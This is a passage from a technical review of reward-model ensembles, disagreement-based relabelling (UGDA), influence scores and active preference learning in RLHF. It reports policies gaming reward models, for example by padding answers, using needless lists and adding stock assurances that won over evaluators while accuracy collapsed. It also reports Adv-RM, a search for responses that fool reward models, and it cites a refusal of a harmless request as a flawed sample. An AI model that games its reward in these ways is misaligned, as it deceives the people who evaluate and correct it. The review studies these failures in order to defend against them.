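These formulas describe averages over many responses, whereas UGDA ranks individual responses from one ensemble. If the errors are normally distributed, with the same variances for every response, a response's disagreement is statistically independent of the error in its mean score, just as the mean and variance of a normal sample are independent. The half of the samples with the highest variance would then have mean rewards no less accurate than the other half. Ranking by disagreement helps only if some responses have both larger errors shared across the ensemble and larger errors specific to each member.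 That is plausible for responses unlike the training pairs, but Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that the estimated uncertainty of language reward models was only weakly related to their error.

### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

A cleverer statistic than the variance would not solve the problem. Take any function h that assigns a number to each response and averages zero over the responses to a prompt. Now suppose that the true quality is really q + h, and that every member's error is really e_j − h. Each member's score is then

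(q + h) + (e_j − h) = q + e_j,

exactly as before. Afrin and Shihab conclude that no calculation on the scores can separate true quality from shared error without further assumptions.

Suppose all five members give answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 0. A may really be 2 points better, or both answers may deserve a 1, with every member overrating A by 1 point and underrating B by 1 point. Disagreement is zero in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. If a person judges the two answers equally good, that is evidence for the second case. A label from outside the ensemble can reveal a shared error because it depends on the answers' true quality, not on the members' scores.

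Errors in outside labels are easy to mistake for errors of the ensemble. If a labeller rates a response 1 point too low, all five members appear to have overrated it by 1 point. Random labelling noise with variance τ² therefore adds τ² to the apparent variance of the mean's error but doesn't affect disagreement. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, noise with a variance of 1 raised the estimate to 1.63. Two labels per response remove this bias if the labels' errors are independent of each other and of the members' errors. Multiplying the mean's apparent error under one label by its apparent error under the other, then averaging over responses, recovers the true variance because the noise terms average to zero. In the simulation, this gave about 0.62 at every noise level.

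Independent labels are hard to get from other models. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families, based on Llama and Mistral, as possible outside judges. Their rankings of responses correlated at 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with known answers, and at −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The choice of judge could nearly double the same ensemble's apparent loss of quality.

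### How much error the members share

How similar the ensemble members' errors are depends partly on the stage of training at which the members begin to differ. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with T5, a family of language models from Google. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five copies that differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy with five different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size. Within each group of 25, accuracy on held-out data had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points, so the models would have looked interchangeable in ordinary testing.

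When two of the largest reward models each picked the best of 16 summaries of a Reddit post, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they came from the same pretraining run and 40% of the time if they came from different runs. With 64 summaries to choose from, the chosen summary's average score rose from 0.67 to 2.88 according to the model that picked it. Other models from the same run gave these summaries 2.63 on average, and models from different runs gave them 2.35. The lower score from different runs suggests that models with the same pretraining share some errors.

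Ensembles of five reward models showed the same pattern. A larger reward model preferred summaries picked by the average single reward model to those from the supervised model 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds and 90.0% for one with different pretraining seeds. Linear heads or LoRA adapters on one transformer, such as UGDA's three adapters, share the same pretraining, so their errors are likely to be more alike than those of separately pretrained models.

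Using reward models from several developers avoids pretraining new ones, but their errors still overlap. Afrin and Shihab measured the errors of four reward models from three families, two based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral, against a held-out Llama-based reward model. They used responses from two small language models. The four reward models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent models on one set of responses and 1.5 on the other, which corresponds to an average error correlation of a little over 0.5. Noise in the held-out model inflates this correlation, so the true value may be lower. In a separate test with two reward models, they fitted s² = 0.84 and ρ = 0.65. With these values, the formula predicts a disagreement of 0.147. The measured value was 0.176, so the formula is roughly right for these reward models.

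*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested language models against much better ground truth. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. For five members with this correlation and s² = 1, the formulas give a variance of 0.51 for the mean's error and a disagreement of 0.49.

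All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Item difficulty explains little of this overlap in errors. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items that had divided people to a similar degree, the average correlation between the models' errors fell to 0.06.

### What optimisation does with the shared part

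A shared error on a rare response does little harm until optimisation favours that response. The simplest case is best-of-n sampling, which Afrin and Shihab analyse for K candidate responses. Let v be the variance of the mean's error, and suppose that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. Leaving aside any constant offset, the amount by which the ensemble overrates the chosen response is, on average, at most

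√(2v · log K).

The chosen response's error is at most the largest of the K errors, which has an expected value of at most √(2v · log K). In expectation, the chosen response is worse than the best of the K candidates by at most twice this amount. An offset shared by every response to a prompt adds to the overrating but does not change which response is chosen.

For five members with s² = 1 and 32 candidates, the bound is 1.58 when ρ = 0.2 and 2.41 when ρ = 0.8. With 1,024 candidates, the bounds are 2.23 and 3.41. Squaring the number of candidates multiplies the bound by only 1.41. If the errors are normally distributed, the share of the overrating that is common to all members is Var(c)/v, or 56% when ρ = 0.2 (0.20/0.36) and 95% when ρ = 0.8 (0.80/0.84). Under the same assumption, disagreement is independent of the mean's error, so the chosen response shows no more disagreement than any other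 candidate, however much the ensemble overrates it.

These are upper limits, and typical results are better. In simulations covering 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of candidates, the overrating reached at most 56% of its limit, and the loss of quality reached at most 12% of its limit. The bound also applies to search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero. Reinforcement learning can break that condition by moving the policy towards responses that all ensemble members overrate.

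Afrin and Shihab then tested real reward models. In the test with two small language models, they had the ensemble pick the best of 32 responses and measured quality with the held-out Llama-based model. Going from one member to four reduced the overrating from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The quality loss fell much less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. They tried only a few combinations of members, so part of the change may come from which models they added rather than how many.

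A better-controlled audit tested every possible subset of five reward models on 320 GSM8K problems, 120 of them held out for the final test. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each problem, which were checked against the known solutions. The answer with the highest mean score across all five reward models was correct for 10% of the test problems, although at least one of the 32 answers was correct for 37%. That 10% was 2.8 percentage points higher than the average for single reward models (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and the ensemble also overestimated the quality of its chosen answers less. No other way of combining scores, including taking the minimum or penalising disagreement, was reliably better than the mean at picking correct answers. The language model was a very weak policy, so these results may not hold for stronger ones.

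Errors that all ensemble members share are easier to see after reinforcement learning. Coste and colleagues had eliminated overoptimisation with cautious ensembles, but their training labels came from a gold reward model. With human preference data, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles only reduced it, and they identified five habits that policies developed because every member rewarded them. In the data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the post. When the reward was for factual consistency in news summaries, the policy left less room for error by writing shorter summaries with fewer numbers.

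Disagreement did reveal some errors in these experiments. Different reward models' rankings became less correlated during reinforcement learning, especially with a weak KL penalty, so the policy was also moving towards responses on which members disagreed. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse responses, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may make the same extrapolation errors.

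Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove what happens as an ensemble grows. They start from a known result: the policy that best trades off reward against the KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β),

where π₀ is the supervised model and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose β = 0.1. If one of five members overrates a response by 0.3, the mean reward rises by 0.06 and the response becomes e^0.6, or 1.8, times as likely relative to the others. If all five overrate it by 0.3, it becomes e³, or 20, times as likely.

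Their theorem treats the ensemble's members as independent draws from a training process, such as repeated runs with different seeds. Let r̄ be the average reward over all the models this process could produce. As the number of members n grows, the true quality of the best policy for the ensemble's mean approaches that of the best policy for r̄, and the gap is at most a constant times 1/√n. If r̄ equals the true reward, the policy approaches the ideal one. If the training process itself produces a bias, such as a preference for lists, r̄ contains that bias and the policy converges to one that exploits it. The paper proves this but does not test ensembles, and the constant can be enormous when β is small.

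Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, saw a late collapse of this kind using language models as evaluators instead of trained reward models. They asked an evaluator whether an answer was correct and used the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. When the 4-billion-parameter policy was its own evaluator, accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training continued for much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy dropped sharply. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer and add empty assurances that this answer was the only logical conclusion.

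They then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy learned to use stock phrases that most of the evaluators accepted. The policy got high rewards by making the evaluators agree, so their agreement did not protect against this failure.

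### Checking samples on which the members agree

UGDA discards the half of its samples with lower reward variance across the ensemble before anyone judges them. A response that all members overrate by a similar amount is likely to be in that half. Its reward stays too high, and further training makes similar responses more common. Relabelling might correct the error by chance if the selected half contains responses with the same flaw on which the members disagree, but the selection rule doesn't make this likely.

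Part of the labelling budget should therefore go to policy samples with high mean reward and low disagreement. This is an inference from the formulas and experiments above, and none of these papers tests it in a relabelling procedure. Afrin and Shihab come closest when they recommend plotting disagreement against error, as measured by an independent judge, to find samples with low disagreement and high error. The samples with high reward and low disagreement should be drawn at random, so that the share of bad responses among those labelled estimates the share in the whole group.

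A small audit can find a common problem. If a fraction p of the samples in the group is badly overrated, the chance that n random samples include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the error rate p is 5%, 59 random samples give a 95% chance of including at least one error. If p is 9.1%, the rate Kohli found when all nine judges agreed, 32 are enough. Measuring the shared error precisely takes far more samples. Afrin and Shihab tried to compute a guaranteed limit on the overrating from 80 pairs of answers to GSM8K problems, but the allowance for sampling error made the limit too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs.

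Some evidence suggests that a few outside labels can help during training. Rentschler and Roberts repeated their long training run with a single evaluator, but included the true answer in the evaluator's prompt for some of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of problems had true answers, and declined only slightly when 1% did. This is likely because the stock phrases were the same for every problem, so a penalty on a few problems discouraged them everywhere. Habits such as writing lists or longer answers are equally general, so a modest number of audited samples might correct them too. However, the true answers in this experiment changed the reward directly, whereas relabelling changes it only through retraining the reward models.

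Relabelling can correct an error that the ensemble's members share only if the labels come from outside the ensemble. Afrin and Shihab ran a pilot in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model went through three rounds of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They chose either the prompts with the most disagreement or random prompts. Both versions took their preference labels from the ensemble's mean score, so neither could correct a shared error. Over three training seeds, choosing by disagreement raised a held-out judge's score by 0.023 on average, but the 95% interval (−0.023 to 0.069) is too wide to show a benefit or rule one out.

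A different AI model does not necessarily make independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text, with three low-cost language models on the same 5,003 human-labelled cases from seven benchmarks. On the cases where one decision model was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its error, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Some of these shared errors may reflect different rating conventions rather than real mistakes, since most of the judges tended to rate more harshly than people did.

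Rao and Callison-Burch also tested a procedure much like relabelling by an AI model. They kept the decision model's verdicts where it was confident and had a language model judge the uncertain cases. Even with the best possible confidence threshold, this was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, and using more expensive language models helped little. Human labellers or exact checks, such as known answers to maths problems, are therefore safer than another language model for samples on which the ensemble agrees.

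## Choosing which policy samples to relabel

Reinforcement learning generates far more policy samples than is practical to relabel. UGDA filters them first by reward variance and then by influence score (the estimated benefit of training on a sample). Each filter halves the set, leaving a quarter for relabelling.

### The two filters on eight samples

The table shows eight invented policy samples, each with scores from three reward models. The variance filter keeps B, C, D and E.

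| Sample | Response | Scores | Mean | Variance | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Short, correct answer | 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 | 1.50 | 0.01 | No |
| B | Correct answer padded to 900 words | 1.1, 1.2, 2.1 | 1.47 | 0.20 | Yes |
| C | Almost the same padded answer to a similar prompt | 1.0, 1.2, 2.0 | 1.40 | 0.19 | Yes |
| D | Incoherent text | −2.5, −0.4, −1.0 | −1.30 | 0.78 | Yes |
| E | Fluent answer containing a false claim | 0.6, 1.5, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.14 | Yes |
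| F | Needless list that all three models overrate | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.00 | 0.01 | No |
| G | Refusal of a harmless request | 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.02 | No |
| H | Clear explanation | 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 | 0.90 | 0.03 | No |

Sample F has the highest mean reward and doesn't deserve it, but the three models share the mistake, so the filter drops it.

The validation set has two subtasks, helpfulness and harmlessness, and UGDA computes an influence score for each. Suppose the four remaining samples score as follows.

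| Sample | Helpful | Harmless | Higher of the two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| D | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Sun and colleagues define the final score as the maximum over subtasks when they present the method, but as the mean of the two when they describe the experiments. Here, ranking by the maximum selects B and C, which are nearly the same answer, so nobody checks the false claim in E, whereas ranking by the mean selects E and B. The argument for the maximum is that a sample can be very informative about harmlessness and uninformative about helpfulness, and the mean would lower its score for that.

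Running the variance filter first saves computation. The variance comes almost free with the reward scores, whereas each influence score needs gradients.

### Deriving the influence score

UGDA takes its influence score from *LESS* (2024), in which Xia, Malladi and colleagues chose data for instruction tuning. Instruction tuning trains a language model on prompts paired with good responses. They had a handful of examples of a particular skill and wanted to find, among about 270,000 training examples, the ones that would best teach it. To do this, they adapted a formula that Pruthi and colleagues had used in 2020 to find mislabelled training data.

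Let z be a training sample, z′ a validation example, and ℓ(z; θ) the loss on z of a model with weights θ. The gradient ∇ℓ is the vector of rates at which the loss changes with each weight. If one training step moves the weights from θₜ to θₜ₊₁, the first-order Taylor expansion of the validation loss gives

ℓ(z′; θₜ₊₁) − ℓ(z′; θₜ) ≈ ⟨∇ℓ(z′; θₜ), θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩,

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. A step of plain gradient descent on z, with learning rate η, moves the weights by −η∇ℓ(z; θₜ). Substituting this gives

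ℓ(z′; θₜ₊₁) − ℓ(z′; θₜ) ≈ −η ⟨∇ℓ(z′; θₜ), ∇ℓ(z; θₜ)⟩.

Suppose a model has two weights and a learning rate of 0.1. If the validation gradient is (1, 1) and the sample's gradient is (2, 1), their inner product is 3, and training on the sample lowers the validation loss by about 0.3. If the sample's gradient is (−2, −1), the loss rises by about 0.3. To cover a whole training run, Xia and colleagues add up the inner products over the epochs, each weighted by that epoch's learning rate.

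Language models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that doesn't step straight along the gradient. It keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and its step follows

Γ(z; θ) = m / √(v + ε),

where ε is a small constant and the division applies to each weight separately. The Adam version of the score therefore puts Γ(z; θ) in place of ∇ℓ(z; θ).

This makes the calculation circular, because m, v and the weights all depend on which samples the model has already trained on. Xia and colleagues avoid this with a warm-up. They train on a random 5% of the data for four epochs, save the model after each, and compute the scores from those four checkpoints. A Llama-2-7B model trained on their selection averaged 49.3 over three benchmarks, compared with 46.0 for a random selection. When they skipped the warm-up and took gradients from the original Llama-2-7B,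 the average was only 46.2.

The last change deals with length. The loss on a response is an average over its tokens (words or pieces of words), so the gradient is an average too, and averages over many tokens tend to be smaller. If the tokens' gradients pointed in unrelated directions, the gradient of an 800-token response would be only a quarter as long as that of a 50-token one. The inner product would then favour short samples heavily, and Xia and colleagues found that this made the selection markedly worse. They use the cosine of the angle between the two vectors instead, which ignores their lengths:

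Inf(z, V) = Σᵢ ηᵢ · cos(ḡ(V; θᵢ), Γ(z; θᵢ)).

Here V is one validation subtask, ḡ is the average gradient over its examples, θᵢ is the checkpoint after epoch i and ηᵢ is that epoch's average learning rate. The correction is especially useful for policy samples, because overoptimisation often produces overlong responses, which the inner product would tend to discard. But the cosine also ignores real differences in effect. A response that the model already produces almost every time has a tiny gradient, so training on it would change the model little, yet it can score as highly as any other.

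### Projecting the gradients

Each gradient has one entry per trainable weight. LoRA adapters shorten it considerably: in Xia and colleagues' setup for Llama-2-7B, the adapters have less than 2% as many weights as the model. That is still too many to store for every sample, so they multiply each gradient g by a random matrix Π with P rows and d columns, whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability:

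g̃ = Πᵀg.

This turns P numbers into d numbers, each the sum of all the original entries with random signs. The inner product of two projected vectors, averaged over random matrices, is exactly d times the original inner product, and the factor d cancels in the cosine. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a single random matrix usually comes close to this average.

For two unrelated gradients, the typical error in the cosine is about 1/√d, which is 0.03 for d = 1,024 and 0.01 for d = 8,192. At d = 1,024, the projection could easily reverse the order of B (0.30) and C (0.28) in the example. Xia and colleagues used d = 8,192 and found that selection improved as d grew. Sun and colleagues tried 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 for UGDA.

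The resulting score reflects more than surface similarity. Given a single Bengali question about a passage, Xia and colleagues' method picked an English question-answering example of the same type, while two simpler methods picked Bengali examples of other tasks. But this result came from training data with known good answers, which policy samples lack.

### Which loss to differentiate

In LESS, ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens of a correct response. Nobody yet knows whether a policy sample's response is good, and Sun and colleagues do not state which loss they differentiate for it. Their description could fit several losses, and the choice among them would change which samples are selected.

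The validation set contains prompts and the responses people chose, without the rejected ones, which suggests that the loss is again cross-entropy. If so, the score estimates how much imitating the policy's response would help the model produce the chosen ones, and it would favour responses that resemble good answers. A response that exploits a flaw in the reward model might score below zero, because imitating it would do harm, and the filter would drop it. Yet a low rating for that response could be one of the most valuable labels available, since it would train the reward models to stop rewarding responses that exploit the flaw.

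The loss might instead be the one UGDA later uses to retrain its reward models, the squared difference between a new rating R (converted to the reward model's scale) and the current score r. Its gradient is

∇(R − r)² = −2(R − r) · ∇r.

Before labelling, ∇r is known but R is not. Training raises r if R turns out to be higher than r, and lowers it if R turns out to be lower. These changes have opposite effects on the validation loss, so the sign of the score can't be calculated in advance. Ranking by absolute value would avoid the problem on both readings, but Sun and colleagues rank by the signed score.

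A third possibility is to choose samples by the policy's own reinforcement learning loss. This needs no new labels, but the loss depends on the reward that relabelling is supposed to check.

Anyone reproducing UGDA also has to decide which model's checkpoints to use and where to get the validation examples. Sun and colleagues took their validation examples from the test sets of the helpful and harmless data, and do not mention excluding them from the later evaluation. A separate validation set would be safer, because selection can otherwise favour samples that suit the test examples.

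### What variance alone would select

Sun and colleagues added the influence filter because they observed that not all high-variance samples are worth relabelling. The eight samples show why variance alone is a poor basis for choosing. The paper's ablation, which removes one filter at a time, supports using both.

Sample D has by far the highest variance, but the models' scores differ only in how bad they rate it. Even its highest score, −0.4, is below the mean of every other sample. Reinforcement learning already discourages the policy from writing text like this, so a label confirming that it is bad would change little. Incoherent text is also easy to find and endlessly varied, so a filter that favours it can use up much of the labelling budget.

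Samples B and C are almost the same, so one label would probably fix both. Variance doesn't reflect this, because it is calculated for each sample separately. The influence score has the same weakness. Xia and colleagues point out that their approximation gives two identical examples equally high scores and predicts that training on both will help twice as much as training on one, which is unlikely.

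UGDA also keeps a fixed fraction of samples rather than those above a fixed level of disagreement. If the reward models agreed closely on almost every sample, UGDA would still keep half the samples, most with trivial variance.

### Choosing pairs of responses

Choosing pairs of responses to label makes it possible to target the disagreements that affect which response the reward models prefer. For each prompt, Asghari and colleagues draw sixteen responses from the current policy, which gives 120 possible pairs. Each of the 100 ensemble members predicts the probability that the first response in a pair would win, and the labeller receives the pair whose predictions have the highest variance.

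In the earlier example with three reward models, this rule would select the pair with predictions of 10%, 50% and 90% (variance 0.107) over the pair with three predictions of 50% (variance zero).

In one of Asghari and colleagues' examples, the task is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a choice between them would provide little information. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

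How much less a disagreement counts on a one-sided pair, such as the earlier one with margins of 5 and 8, follows from a simple approximation. If the members' margins are close together and p is the probability at their average, then

Var(probability) ≈ [p(1 − p)]² · Var(margin).

The factor in front is 0.0625 when p = 0.5 and 0.0023 when p = 0.95, so the same spread in the margin counts 28 times as much for an evenly matched pair as for a one-sided one.

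Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give a theoretical reason for preferring evenly matched pairs. Many selection methods look only at the width of the confidence interval around a margin. Suppose the interval for one pair runs from 1 to 5 and for another from −0.3 to 0.7. The first is four times as wide, but it lies entirely above zero, so the preferred response is already clear. The second includes zero, and a label could settle which response is better. Zhao and Jun therefore distribute labels so as to make the largest value of

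(uncertainty in the margin) / |true margin|

as small as possible over all pairs. The true margins are unknown at the start, so their algorithm approximates this distribution as labels come in.

A method that aims to rank every pair correctly needs many labels for close pairs. If 70% of people prefer one response, it takes about 24 labels on that pair alone for a 95% confidence interval to exclude 50%. If 52% prefer it, it takes about 2,400. A reward model can share information between similar pairs, which lowers these numbers, but close pairs still need many more labels. Ranking a close pair wrongly also does little harm to the policy, because the two responses are nearly equally good. The best pairs to relabel are those on which the ensemble members strongly disagree about the winner, not those that every member considers close.

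In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found evidence against choosing by uncertainty alone. They collected responses from 30 open-weight language models and compared several rules for picking two responses per prompt to label. One rule, InfoMax, picks the pair with the widest range of plausible preference probabilities. Another, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the highest plausible probability that one response beats the other, so it tends to pick a good response and a bad one. Suppose one pair has a predicted margin of 0 ± 1.5, which gives a probability between 0.18 and 0.82, and another has a margin of 2.5 ± 0.5, which gives a probability between 0.88 and 0.95. InfoMax picks the first pair because its range is wider, and DeltaUCB picks the second because its upper limit is higher.

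DeltaUCB and a randomised rule that also seeks large quality gaps produced better datasets than InfoMax, both for training reward models and for fine-tuning language models. This result may not carry over to relabelling, because Melikidze and colleagues built a dataset from nothing, with responses from many models. Clear contrasts help a model that has yet to learn the basics, but an ensemble already trained on thousands of preference pairs will get most one-sided comparisons right, and relabelling has to find the ones it gets wrong. Even so, the result shows that the most uncertain pair is not necessarily the best one to train on.

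*UGDA* could use pairs with little extra work. Sun and colleagues train the policy for two epochs, so most prompts should have at least two stored responses, although they come from different versions of the policy. Comparing these responses would also remove the prompt-level offsets that distort the variance of single scores.

In a related method, *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends uncertain pairs to a stronger language model during reinforcement learning and uses its judgments to calculate the policy's next update. The reward model is not trained on these judgments, so it would be just as uncertain about a similar pair later. The paper suggests adding these judgments to the reward model's training data but does not test this.

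### Avoiding near-duplicates in a batch

Labelling and retraining happen in batches. A single label might remove most of the uncertainty about ten similar samples, but all ten go to the labeller before the reward models are retrained on that label.

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, saw this happen. They started with about 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries that people had already labelled, hid the labels, and revealed them in batches of 320. There were only about 14,000 different posts, so each appeared in six or seven comparisons on average. As a baseline, they chose comparisons by BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement), which scores each one by

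U = H(p̄) − (1/k) Σ H(pᵢ).

H is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome, pᵢ is member i's predicted probability, and p̄ is the average prediction. U is 0.245 in natural-log units for predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and zero for three predictions of 0.5, so BALD behaves much like the variance rule. Only about 70% of the posts in a typical BALD batch were distinct, and the first batch included some posts more than ten times.

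Their own method, BAL-PM, adds a bonus for prompts unlike those already selected. It represents each prompt x by a vector from the frozen language model and chooses the comparison with the highest value of

U + β · [log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1)].

D(x) is twice the distance from x to its 13th-nearest neighbour in the whole dataset, so it is large for unusual prompts. n(x) is the number of already selected prompts closer to x than that neighbour. The digamma function ψ grows roughly like a logarithm, so the first selected neighbour lowers the bracket by 1, the second by 1/2 and the third by 1/3. With β = 0.01, the first selected neighbour lowers a candidate's score by 0.01. This penalty is small compared with the 0.245 above, so it mainly affects the choice between candidates with similar values of U.

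BAL-PM updates the counts n(x) after each choice but not the uncertainty estimates, so a whole batch needs only one round of training. For most of the experiment, no batch contained the same prompt twice. BAL-PM needed fewer labels than BALD or random choice to predict preferences equally well. Removing either the uncertainty term or the diversity term made it perform worse, and replacing U with the total uncertainty H(p̄), which includes the aleatoric part, made it perform much worse.

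The diversity term is computed only from prompts, which is a limitation for policy samples. A policy that has learned to pad its answers will do so on many unrelated prompts, and BAL-PM would treat those samples as diverse. Including the response in the vector would help, but incoherent responses could then get high diversity scores, which would bring back the problem with sample D. Melo and colleagues warn that nonsensical prompts may get such scores if the language model spreads them widely through its representation space.

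### Searching for responses that fool the reward model

UGDA depends on the policy to produce samples on which the reward models disagree. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train a separate policy to find such samples. Their method, Adv-RM, looks for responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low.

Both models' scores are first rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With R₁ for the target's score and R₂ for the other model's, the search policy receives the reward

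R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) > T(x), and R₁(x, y) minus a large penalty otherwise.

The threshold T(x) is the target's average score for ordinary responses to the same prompt, and λ is between 8 and 12. The high λ separates serious disagreements from harmless ones. For example, two responses with scores (R₁, R₂) of (0.5, −1.5) and (2.5, 0.5) both have a gap of 2, so a variance filter would rank them equally. With λ = 10, the search policy receives a reward of 15.5 for the first response and −2.5 for the second, which both models score above average.

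Adv-RM keeps the responses it finds that pass the threshold and whose weighted difference R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. If the differences were normally distributed, about 2.5% of ordinary responses would pass this second test. UGDA keeps a fixed fraction of responses, whereas this test would keep very few if the two models agreed.

Bukharin and colleagues first tried this with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and two 8-billion-parameter reward models that differed only in the order of their training data. They counted a strict success when the target scored a response above average and the gold model placed it in roughly the bottom few per cent. On the training prompts, Adv-RM succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 3% for a policy deliberately overtrained against the target. Removing parts of the method shows which matter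 for selection:

| Version | Strict success rate |
|---|---|
| Full Adv-RM | 92.9% |
| Without the final filter | 73.3% |
| With equal weights for the two models | 16.4% |
| Without the reward threshold | 0% |

With equal weights, the search can settle on responses that both models score highly, but to different degrees. It can also find responses that both models score poorly if there is no threshold. These failures suggest that a relabelling filter should consider the level of the reward as well as the disagreement, whereas UGDA's variance filter uses only the disagreement.

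The same experiment also measured the correlation between disagreement and the gold score, which was −0.05 among ordinary responses and −0.70 among the responses that Adv-RM found. The paper uses one symbol for both the plain disagreement and the weighted difference, so it is unclear which measure was used for these correlations. If it was plain disagreement, ranking ordinary policy samples by variance may do little to identify the bad ones until some samples have unusually high variance.

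Adv-RM was also effective against three leading reward models. Human judges preferred the ordinary response to Adv-RM's in 100% of cases for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron 70B and 79% for its Nemotron 340B. For the overtrained policy, the figures were 18% to 24%. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long text with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to text without punctuation.

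Adv-RM adds the responses it finds to the training data without relabelling them. It treats each one as bad and makes it the rejected half of a preference pair, with an ordinary response as the chosen half. About 1,000 such pairs gave the best results, and adding more made the policy worse, perhaps because the pairs were too alike. After two rounds of searching and retraining, the search no longer succeeded. Policies trained with Adv-RM's reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with ordinary ones, although their best performance was only slightly higher. With two rounds, the whole process takes about three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF.

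Assuming that every response is bad saves labels but introduces errors. For Nemotron 340B, human judges did not prefer the ordinary response in 21% of pairs, though they may have considered some of these ties. Labelling the responses instead would catch such cases, and 1,000 responses is a modest number to label. The search may also find flaws that ordinary training would never reach. Bukharin and colleagues observed that the overtrained policy often wrote good responses with small quirks, such as too much formatting, rather than gibberish. A labelling budget could therefore cover both responses from the search and samples from the real policy. Neither source would reveal an error that both reward models share, since Adv-RM needs the second model to score the response low.

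## Getting new labels and converting them to reward scores

GPT-4 or a person rates the samples that remain after UGDA's two filters, and UGDA converts each rating into a reward that its ensemble members can learn.

### Rating each sample from 1 to 5

Sun and colleagues use the same prompt to ask GPT-4 and human labellers for one overall rating that covers correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness. The table paraphrases the five ratings and shows how often the human labellers and GPT-4 chose each one. The last column gives the share of samples on which the human ratings matched GPT-4's.

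| Rating | Meaning | People | GPT-4 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seriously wrong or harmful | 24.9% | 23.6% | 84.9% |
| 2 | Partly wrong or questionable | 21.3% | 22.3% | 90.3% |
| 3 | Correct, harmless and useful | 19.8% | 18.8% | 88.5% |
| 4 | Accurate, respectful and very informative | 17.6% | 19.2% | 84.1% |
| 5 | Accurate, in-depth and entirely harmless | 16.4% | 16.1% | 90.2% |

The match is about 87% when weighted by how often each rating occurs. Two labellers who picked ratings independently with these frequencies would match on only 20% of samples. The 87% match is surprisingly high, given that InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time when they only had to pick the better of two responses. Because of this, Sun and colleagues used GPT-4's ratings in their further experiments.

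They do not report how many samples or labellers were in the comparison. The number of samples matters because a match of 85% would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points with 20 samples per rating, but 3.5 with 400. They also do not report how often people agreed with one another, whether people rated without seeing GPT-4's answers, or whether the mismatches were mostly small (a 4 against a 5) or large (a 1 against a 5).

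The prompt leaves some cases unclear. Sample G in the earlier example, which refuses a harmless request, contains no error and does no harm, but it gives no useful information, so no rating fits it. Ratings 4 and 5 require extensive or in-depth answers, but labellers must also watch for verbosity. Sample B, the correct answer padded to 900 words, could reasonably get a 3 or a 4. This ambiguity is a problem because reward models often overrate long answers.

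### Turning a rating into a reward

A rating of 4 has no fixed meaning on a reward model's scale, and each member has its own scale. UGDA therefore converts the rating separately for each member:

1. Sort the member's scores for the policy samples from lowest to highest.
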